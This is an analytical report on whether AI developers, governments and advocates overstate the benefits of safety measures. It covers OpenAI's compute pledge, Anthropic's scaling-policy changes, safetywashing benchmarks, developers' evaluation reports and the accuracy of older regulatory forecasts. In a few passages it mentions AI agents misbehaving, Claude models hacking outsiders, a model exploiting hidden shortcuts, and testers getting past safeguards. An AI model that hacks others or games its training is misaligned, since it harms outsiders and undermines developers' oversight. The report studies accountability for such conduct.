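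For example, suppose the road is worth 120, the low bid is 100, the high bid is 150 and the overrun is 50. The government should accept low bids if more than 60 per cent of contractors are able. If 70 per cent are able, it gains 5 on average, although three in ten roads go 50 per cent over budget. The government therefore does better by accepting low bids than by refusing to build, even though it knows that some bidders are bluffing.

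The first of the paper's two remedies is to make the contractor pay a share *f* of any overrun, so that an unable contractor that bids low gets *R* − *fC*. Cantarelli and colleagues find that this can lead contractors to bid honestly. But if the government rejects high bids, an honest unable contractor gets nothing, so it has no incentive to bid honestly unless *fC* is greater than *R*. In the example, if winning is worth 10, the contractor has to pay more than a fifth of the overrun.

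The other remedy is to check past performance. Suppose only half of contractors are able, so that the government would lose 5 on average by accepting every low bid. Suppose also that the check passes 80 per cent of able contractors and 20 per cent of unable ones. If the government accepts low bids only from contractors who pass, it gains 5 on average.

The model is about costs, but similar reasoning applies to safety benefits. The equivalent of the low bid is a claim that a safeguard removes most of a risk. Developers will make this claim whether their safeguards are good or poor if it wins customers or permission, is as easy to make when false as when true, and cannot be tested before the decision.

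Safety claims are harder to police than bids because an overrun always produces a bill, whereas a weak safeguard may go unnoticed for years. If people discover the failure only with probability *v*, the expected penalty is *vfC*, which must exceed *R*. With a one in ten chance of discovery, the penalty must be ten times as large to have the same effect. The game also assumes that contractors know whether they are able. A developer may sincerely believe in a safeguard that doesn't work, and would then send the decider the same message as a developer who is bluffing.

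*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges between competing developers. Unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, but a developer that cuts corners loses everything with probability *p*ᵣ. Developers end up cutting corners, even though they would all be better off working safely, when *p*ᵣ is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the range is 33 to 78 per cent. Some developers in the model pledge to work safely and then cut corners, to exploit rivals who work safely only under an agreement. Punishing broken pledges makes safe work more common in this range, but a breach can be punished only if someone sees it.

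### Where AI developers need approval

Most AI models still need no licence, and in most countries a company can release a general-purpose model without asking the government. Exceptions include some medical software in the United States and public chatbots in China, where providers must register them with the authorities.

The US government has moved towards reviewing the most advanced models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a June order under which developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. The order did not let officials approve or block a release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts in July about whether the reviews were truly voluntary. The White House completed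 the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not see what developers had to show to satisfy the reviewers.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the government firmer powers over AI, but Congress had passed none of them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

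- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary reviews work rather like a licence in practice.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the companies used them internally as well as before public release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.
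- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says an earlier version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for advanced models. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

MONITOR would most closely resemble the Treasury's decision on a business case, because a developer would need approval before going ahead. That would give developers a stronger reason to present their safeguards favourably, but it would also let officials demand evidence while they could still refuse.

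The best-known case in which a leading AI developer needed official consent was OpenAI's 2025 plan to restructure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a public mission as well as profit. A lot of money depended on the plan, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could reduce its planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court.

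In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Under the terms, the nonprofit keeps a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

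The attorneys general were acting to protect a charity's assets and mission, not to judge whether any particular model was safe. Their terms specify who can stop a release, but not how much the committee should reduce risk. OpenAI had good reason to appear committed to safety during the review, but it did not have to forecast a safety benefit that anyone could later compare with the result.

Since developers rarely need a licence, they usually make safety claims to win investment, trust or lighter regulation. Delaney, Guest and Williams note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that a good reputation for safety probably helps a company attract staff and customers. A developer that persuades lawmakers its voluntary safeguards are adequate may also avoid a costly law. Such claims can be worth as much as a railway grant, but there may be no single decision that depends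 on them.

### How the three groups compare

The table applies the five conditions to each group. "Advocates" here includes safety researchers who apply for grants.

| Condition | Developers | Governments | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for money or approval | Strong. They compete for investors, customers and staff. | Moderate. Ministries compete for budgets, and legislators for support for their bills. | Strong. Many groups seek the same grants and the same lawmakers' attention. |
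| Promoter knows more than decider | Strong. They hold the models and the unpublished test results. | Mixed. Officials know their own programmes but rely on developers for much of their information about models. | Weak for claims about companies' models, but stronger for claims about their own research. |
| Late or missing results | Mixed. Users soon notice some failures, but safeguards against rare disasters may never face a real test. | Strong. Laws take years to pass and apply, and the politicians may have left office. | Strong. Research can take years to reach products, and campaigns may never produce a law. |
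| No penalty for being wrong | Mixed. Customers can leave and victims can sue, but many claims are too vague to disprove. | Fairly strong. Auditors and opponents can embarrass ministers, who seldom pay personally. | Fairly strong. Funders can refuse the next grant but rarely ask for the last one back. |
| Hard to stop | Weak for safety policies, strong for the models and data centres they help to justify. | Strong. Agencies and laws tend to outlast the arguments for them. | Weak. Most grants end on a fixed date. |

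Developers have the greatest advantage in information. In a letter to Senate leaders published in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups say that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do (ARI, 2026). The signatories want compulsory audits, so they have reason to stress the problem, but outsiders do depend on developers for access.

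The sponsors of SAFE AI illustrate the government's double role as judge and promoter. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Jacobs argues that Americans' safety should not depend on a company's promise. She and her colleagues also have to win support for their own promise that the bill will make people safer. However, Beyer asked experts for criticism before the sponsors finished the text, and promoters who only wanted approval would have less reason to do that.

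Advocates usually have less money at stake and less private information. But their claims are often about rare or distant events, so years may pass without any result that could prove them wrong. Like rail promoters, they compete for scarce funds and their results come late, but they have much less information that they could hide.

Lock-in works differently for AI developers than for railways. A company can drop a safety policy much more easily than it can abandon a data centre. If a safety promise helps it win permission or money for a large model, it may continue with the model after dropping the promise.

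### What discourages exaggeration

Legal exposure gives developers a reason to be careful, because a confident public statement about a safeguard can become evidence in a lawsuit and some laws penalise false statements about safety. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. SAFE AI would increase this pressure by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. In the signalling game, a company whose safeguards don't work would then bear a larger share of the loss.

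The risk of a lawsuit can also make companies vaguer, because a promise to "take safety seriously" is harder to challenge than a promise to block 95 per cent of dangerous requests. Liability may therefore discourage specific exaggerations but leave investors and officials with even less to check.

Employees can reveal what a company knows but has not published. The coalition's letter cites several whistleblower accounts from the summer of 2026 among the reasons for binding rules. But employees can be penalised for speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Planners who objected to inflated passenger forecasts similarly risked their careers.

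Companies have less reason to deliver safety benefits that customers can't see, and can overstate them more easily. If a chatbot gives offensive answers, users notice and complain, so a developer that exaggerates how well it prevents such answers will soon be embarrassed. Delaney and colleagues found that research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI favoured work with commercial uses. Of 80 safety papers that the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, 39 per cent were about improving human feedback in training, a technique that also makes chatbots more helpful. None was specifically about the dangers of many AI systems interacting.

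Promoters may mislead people even when they get quick feedback. Flyvbjerg and colleagues contrast weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback and have no reason to lie, with computer game companies. Game companies also learn quickly whether they have met a release date, but they keep announcing dates they will miss because this discourages customers from buying a rival's game. An AI developer could similarly gain from announcing a safeguard even if users found its flaws within a week.

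Governments and advocates have critics too. Opposition politicians look for failures in a minister's programme, and researchers who want the same grant have reason to find mistakes in each other's work. These critics can judge whether an argument is sound, but they often have no results to check it against.

### Do developers gain by describing AI as dangerous?

Critics of AI companies sometimes argue that warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising, because describing AI as dangerous makes a developer's product seem powerful and its safeguards seem valuable. The safety-benefit formula supports the point about safeguards, because doubling the stated baseline risk doubles the apparent benefit.

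A developer that overstates the risk from its product makes its safeguard look more valuable, but it also makes the product look more dangerous even with the safeguard in place. Suppose a safeguard halves a 2 per cent risk, leaving 1 per cent. If the developer says the original risk was 4 per cent, the apparent benefit rises from 1 percentage point to 2, and the apparent remaining risk rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. The developer gains from this mainly if people credit it for the safeguard but blame the danger on AI in general or on careless rivals.

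Warnings could also help established companies by leading to rules that keep out competitors. Han and colleagues note that heavy regulation is harder on start-ups than on large companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. The company could have benefited from a licensing system, though it could also have supported one because it believed the risks were real.

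Events in 2026 suggest that warnings have drawbacks for developers as well. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterward, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns. More government scrutiny followed. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites warnings from industry executives as a reason to act. Less than three months later, he introduced a bill that would stop developers from releasing advanced models without approval. A company that exaggerated the danger just to sell its products would have taken a considerable risk.

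Such a company would benefit most from getting credit for the warning and then facing a law that requires little of it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, accuses Anthropic of something close to this, arguing that a draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft is evidence that Anthropic's policy proposals can fall short of its warnings, but not that the warnings are exaggerated. A company that sincerely fears AI may still want to protect its business, or may think a stronger bill could not pass.

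There is also some evidence that developers' concern about risk is sincere. Delaney and colleagues point out that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three companies they studied, so the concern came before the products it might now help sell. They add that commercial pressure may grow as the financial stakes rise.

The argument that high estimates of danger are self-serving fits advocates and government safety programmes better than it fits developers. Advocates and government programmes don't develop models, so a higher baseline risk makes their proposals look more valuable without making a product of their own look worse.

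## Have AI developers' safety promises and claims held up?

AI developers promise effort, such as spending money or computing power on safety research, and conduct, such as testing a model before release. They also make claims about effects, for example that a model is safe because its safeguards work. Few such claims are as easy to test as a forecast of passenger numbers. Outsiders can check some of the promises, but a developer could keep every promise and still reduce risk by less than people expected.

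### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and safety researchers compete for it with colleagues building products.

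OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to the promised share. The team got its chips through an ordinary budget that the company reviewed each quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, which supports part of the sources' account.

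OpenAI had not made clear how it would measure the 20 per cent. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get an equal amount each year or most of it in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", in July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute later quadrupled, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would be only a twentieth of the new total.

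In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said its compute commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said then that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, while the letter referred to AI safety in general, which could include routine work on current products. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still nominally meet the pledge. Outsiders would need a breakdown of its compute use to tell whether it had.

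This doesn't establish that OpenAI's leaders were insincere in 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November of that year, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. That looks like a change of plan. Another source said the problems had existed from the start, in which case OpenAI may have announced the figure without working out how to deliver it. Internal budgets from July 2023 would be better evidence of intent than either account.

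### The White House and Seoul commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, label AI-generated content, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what each company published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question and disagreed on 117, often because the commitments were vague. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

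The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 scores of zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that cannot be right. No company scored above two thirds, so with 11 zeros the average could be at most 21 per cent.)

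A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models automatically received full marks. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

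Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for advancing safety research in the same year that it disbanded the Superalignment team. They asked whether a company had taken some step towards each commitment, not whether it had done as much as it promised, so a company could score highly and still fall far short on a particular pledge.

The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. Every company reported what its models could do, as the commitments required, but companies already advertise their models' abilities to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did.

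The Biden White House set up no way to monitor the voluntary AI commitments, which depended on the companies' continued goodwill. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, only some of the 16 companies said explicitly that they would keep them, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that no binding US rules ensured they would follow through. Many did, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with frameworks by early 2026. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists, but it is itself a set of promises that the company can rewrite.

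### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind.

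In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version without this commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It added that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards it had planned for the most capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

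Competition was another reason. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

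These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic could have foreseen several of them. It already had competitors in 2023, and by its own account it recognised then that it would probably struggle to provide the later safeguards alone. It hoped governments would help by the time it needed those safeguards. The promise therefore always depended on what others did.

The policy did contain an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say that many people still took the promise to pause as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

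Anthropic did keep the part of the policy that had come to apply. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards required for models that might help people with modest resources to make chemical or biological weapons, including filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and it has not withdrawn them. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to develop better filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The claim about filters is easier to believe than the suggestion that the policy influenced other companies, which might have published frameworks anyway because governments were also asking for them.

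Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it did so before its models reached the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied. But a promise to pause despite competitive pressure gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it when that pressure arrives. Anyone who counted on a pause should have set the probability of delivery in the safety-benefit formula well below 100 per cent. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

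The new policy moves protection against theft by foreign governments from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their frameworks without publishing anything more. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May 2026, which shows how easily a company can revise such a policy.

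Anthropic appears to have changed its plan, and its early promise may have sounded firmer than it was. No published document suggests that Anthropic intended from the start to abandon the promise.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a signed statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it. It also says Anthropic is racing to be the first to build the very systems it warns about, ones that improve themselves and escape human control.

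*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include safety researchers, critics of AI's current harms, and people who want AI developed as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Any exaggeration of the company's safety could have affected a share sale that raised over $81 billion.

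The number and variety of signatures show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they are weak evidence for the specific charges. Some signatories run other AI companies. Anthropic also announced the February change and explained it at length on its website, so "quietly" is an odd description.

The charge that Anthropic is racing to build what it warns about is harder to judge. According to Constantin, the centre complains that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that a company at the forefront of AI can do far more to raise safety standards across the industry. If he is right, Anthropic can consistently warn about AI while racing to build it. But the same argument supports whatever would make Anthropic most successful, so his sincerity is not enough to show that the strategy reduces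 risk.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers often cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, as evidence that their safety work has an effect. But a new model may score better on a safety benchmark only because it is more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this could happen. The term means presenting something that does little for safety, such as a general gain in capability, as progress on safety.

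They began by giving each language model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark so that its results had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This produced a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the set of weights that best captures how the models differ. The capability score of model *i* is its weighted total:

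**Capability scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ**

This one score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

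| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | The model copes with questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | The model gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer the model's answers to those of other models | 0.62 |
| Human Jailbreaks | The model resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
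| WMDP, biology | The model lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. MT-Bench, which researchers use to measure whether a model does what people want, was therefore at least as strongly correlated with general capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with capability or training compute.

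Suppose a developer's new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 70 for its previous model. If other models of similar capability average 79, the developer's safety work may account for only one point of the gain. The other nine points are deadweight, because they would probably have come with the extra capability anyway. The new model may be more truthful, but crediting the whole improvement to safety work would be misleading.

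Greater capability can also increase other risks. The strong negative correlation for WMDP means that more capable models tended to know more that could help someone make a weapon. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as safer by reporting only MT-Bench, and a critic could present it as more dangerous by reporting only WMDP.

The study shows that developers could safetywash, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The problem affected half of the benchmarks but may affect a smaller share of safety claims, because developers may rely mostly on the better benchmarks. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since a test of something irrelevant would also have one. The language models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety,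 which later organised the statement against Anthropic, but they published their code so that others could check the results.

Ren and colleagues suggest that some safetywashing is public relations and some is an attempt to win grants. They say it can also happen without any intent to mislead, because people tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, even if the same work would count as ordinary capability research from other authors.

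### Do developers' test results support their conclusions?

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. If the model does badly enough, the developer can argue that it is safe to release without special safeguards. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined reports of such tests by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found that the companies rarely explained why the results meant that a model was safe.

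OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that the model was close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point. It did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported giving Gemini 2.5 Pro six multiple-choice tests of weapons-related knowledge but did not compare its scores with people's. Anthropic said that its Sonnet 4 model was below its threshold of concern for biological weapons but did not make clear which tests determined that conclusion.

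The reports were weaker on some subjects than on others. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's low scores on hacking tests suggested a lack of dangerous ability, though the company hadn't published its thresholds.

Stein-Perlman also argued that developers underestimated their models by testing them badly. Anthropic gave its Sonnet 3.6 model a score of 0.21 on some AI research tasks, while METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had scored the same model at 0.51 on the same tasks. Google DeepMind raised one of its results from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts instead of one. He calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how large such errors usually are.

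Weak testing makes a model's baseline risk look too low, which suits a developer that wants to release the model without expensive safeguards. Critics of AI advertising complain about the opposite error, exaggerated danger. Weak testing isn't necessarily deliberate. Getting the best performance out of a model takes time and skill, so a tight release date would produce the same error. Developers may also have good reasons to withhold details of biology tests, but they could usually say what score would have worried them.

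The claims about biology did not last long. Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. They now argued that the models were safe because filters blocked harmful answers and because the companies could stop extremists from stealing the weights. The earlier claims may have been correct for earlier models, but the change shows that such conclusions may soon stop being true.

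In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

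Relying on safeguards shifts the uncertainty in the safety-benefit formula to how much of the risk the filters remove. Outside testers have sometimes got past published safeguards.

In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set Anthropic a goal for 2027: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, should reliably detect most model problems. This was a goal rather than a forecast, and at the end of 2026 it is too early to call it a failure. It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because researchers would need to know how many problems there are, including those that no method has found. They could plant known problems in test models and count how many the method detects, but problems that arise naturally may be harder to find.

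### When developers publish bad news

Developers sometimes disclose things that make them look worse. OpenAI has published cases in which its own AI agents misbehaved, Anthropic has admitted that it could no longer show biological risk to be low, and in October 2026 Google described a training error that had hidden some of a model's shortcuts. Such disclosures are more credible than good news, because a company that cared only about its image would have preferred to keep quiet. But they are an incomplete record, because the company usually chooses which problems to describe and when.

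Also in October, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed decisions by Anthropic that seemed at odds with its safety mission. Amodei listed steps that he said had helped safety and cost the company money. They included supporting a Californian safety law when regulation was unpopular, imposing strict filters on biological topics, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

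Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were costly, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Costly steps are better evidence of a company's motives than promises are. In the signalling game, an unable contractor could bluff because a low bid cost it nothing extra, whereas a company that cares little about safety has less reason to turn away paying customers. But a measure's cost doesn't show how much it improves safety, since a filter can lose a company a lot of business and still miss the few users it is meant to stop.

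Amodei also accepted that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which its Claude model had hacked outsiders. Anthropic had written that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. It later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic had made a reassuring claim about the cause of a failure before it had good enough evidence. Again, the correction doesn't show whether anyone intended to mislead.

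Some reassuring claims have held up under outside review. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low. METR's agreement is better support than the company's word alone, but it is also a judgement about risk rather than a count of harm avoided.

### How the choice of cases affects the picture

The best-known cases are probably worse than average, because journalists are more likely to report that a company failed to deliver a promised fifth of its compute or dropped a promise to pause than that it ran the tests it said it would. OpenAI and Anthropic also appear so often partly because they promised more than most companies, and so had more promises to break.

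Companies that publish more of their safety test results are easier to criticise. Stein-Perlman could criticise OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in detail because they had released their results. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but did not share the results, and Amazon gave no results from testing its Nova models. Counting published criticisms would therefore make Meta and Amazon look better than they deserve.

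Other failures never come to light, because outsiders can rarely see how a company divides its compute and insiders may be afraid to talk. Kahn's account depended on people who feared losing their jobs or their shares. A promise as vague as "empowering" a safety team is almost impossible to break, so it is unlikely to appear in a list of broken promises.

The White House study avoids some of these problems because Wang and colleagues scored every company that signed, whether or not anyone had complained about it. But its average score of 53 per cent measures public evidence of the companies' conduct. It can't be compared with the 34 per cent shortfall in rail passengers, because the companies never forecast how much harm their commitments would prevent.

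## Do governments overstate what their AI safety programmes and rules will achieve?

US federal agencies estimate the costs and benefits of a major rule before they issue it. Researchers have since checked how accurate the estimates were for some older rules, such as those on air bags, pesticides and dust in cotton mills. These rules resemble AI regulation more closely than railways do, because their main benefit is preventing harm.

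### Forecasts for older safety rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that reviews major federal rules. OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* compares forecasts with later estimates for 47 rules that five agencies issued between 1975 and 1996. OMB called a forecast accurate if the later estimate was within 25 per cent of it.

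| Forecast of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 22 | 11 | 14 | 0 |

For 15 of the rules, researchers had not checked both benefits and costs, and OMB assumed that any unchecked forecast was accurate. Leaving those rules out makes little difference. Among the other 32, the forecast ratio of benefits to costs was too high for 15 and too low for nine.

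The benefit forecasts were less accurate than the table suggests. Twelve of the 18 accurate ones were for pesticide bans, where the benefit was measured as the amount of pesticide farmers stopped using. A ban reduces pesticide use by definition, whether or not anyone is healthier. Without the 13 pesticide rules, 18 of the remaining 26 benefit forecasts were too high, six were accurate and two were too low.

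The accuracy of benefit estimates varied by agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, overestimated benefits for 11 of the 12 rules that researchers could check. Later studies found no benefit from three of them, on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) overestimated benefits for five of its eight rules, but it was the only agency to underestimate any. OMB thought NHTSA had the best record of the five agencies, and cited research that found its evaluation programme far less politicised than OSHA's.

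Some of the errors were very large. NHTSA overestimated the benefit of cars' third brake light by a factor of eight and forecast only about half its cost, so the actual benefit-cost ratio was about one sixteenth of the forecast. The light was still very good value. Air bags were also still a fairly good investment, although the forecast had overstated their effectiveness at saving lives by a factor of three or more. A rule can therefore be worth having even if its forecast was inflated.

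OMB noted that the pattern fits a prediction of public-choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics: organisations tend to produce information that favours their own actions. Other explanations fit too. One is failed delivery, as with OSHA's rules for coke ovens and lead smelters, which relied on engineering controls that proved infeasible. More than ten years later, the agency still could not enforce its limits through those controls. One of OMB's reviewers noted that agencies sometimes intend a forecast as an upper limit. The selection effect could also contribute, if agencies favour rules with high forecast benefits. OMB did not examine what officials privately believed, so its results are not evidence that anyone misled the public.

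The 47 rules may also be unrepresentative, because they make up less than a tenth of the major rules from the period and OMB could not tell why researchers had picked them. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, reviewed OMB's reports and related research. He found retrospective analyses he could use to judge economic merit for only five rules, all from NHTSA.

### Harm that fell without the rule

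OSHA issued a rule in November 2000 to reduce injuries from repetitive or awkward work. It predicted that cases would fall from 647,344 a year to 517,344 after ten years. Congress overturned the rule a few months later, before it had taken effect. Even without the rule, the number of cases had dropped to 435,180 by 2003.

Injuries fell by about 212,000 without the rule, more than the 130,000 OSHA had predicted with it. If the rule had been kept, OSHA could have compared injuries before and after and announced that it had beaten its forecast by 63 per cent. OMB suggested that employers already had strong reasons to act, because injuries cost them money in compensation and lost work.

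OMB then argued that the rule would probably have been counterproductive, which doesn't follow. The figures show that the baseline was wrong, but they can't show whether the rule would have prevented any further injuries, or how many.

### Why costs can be overestimated too

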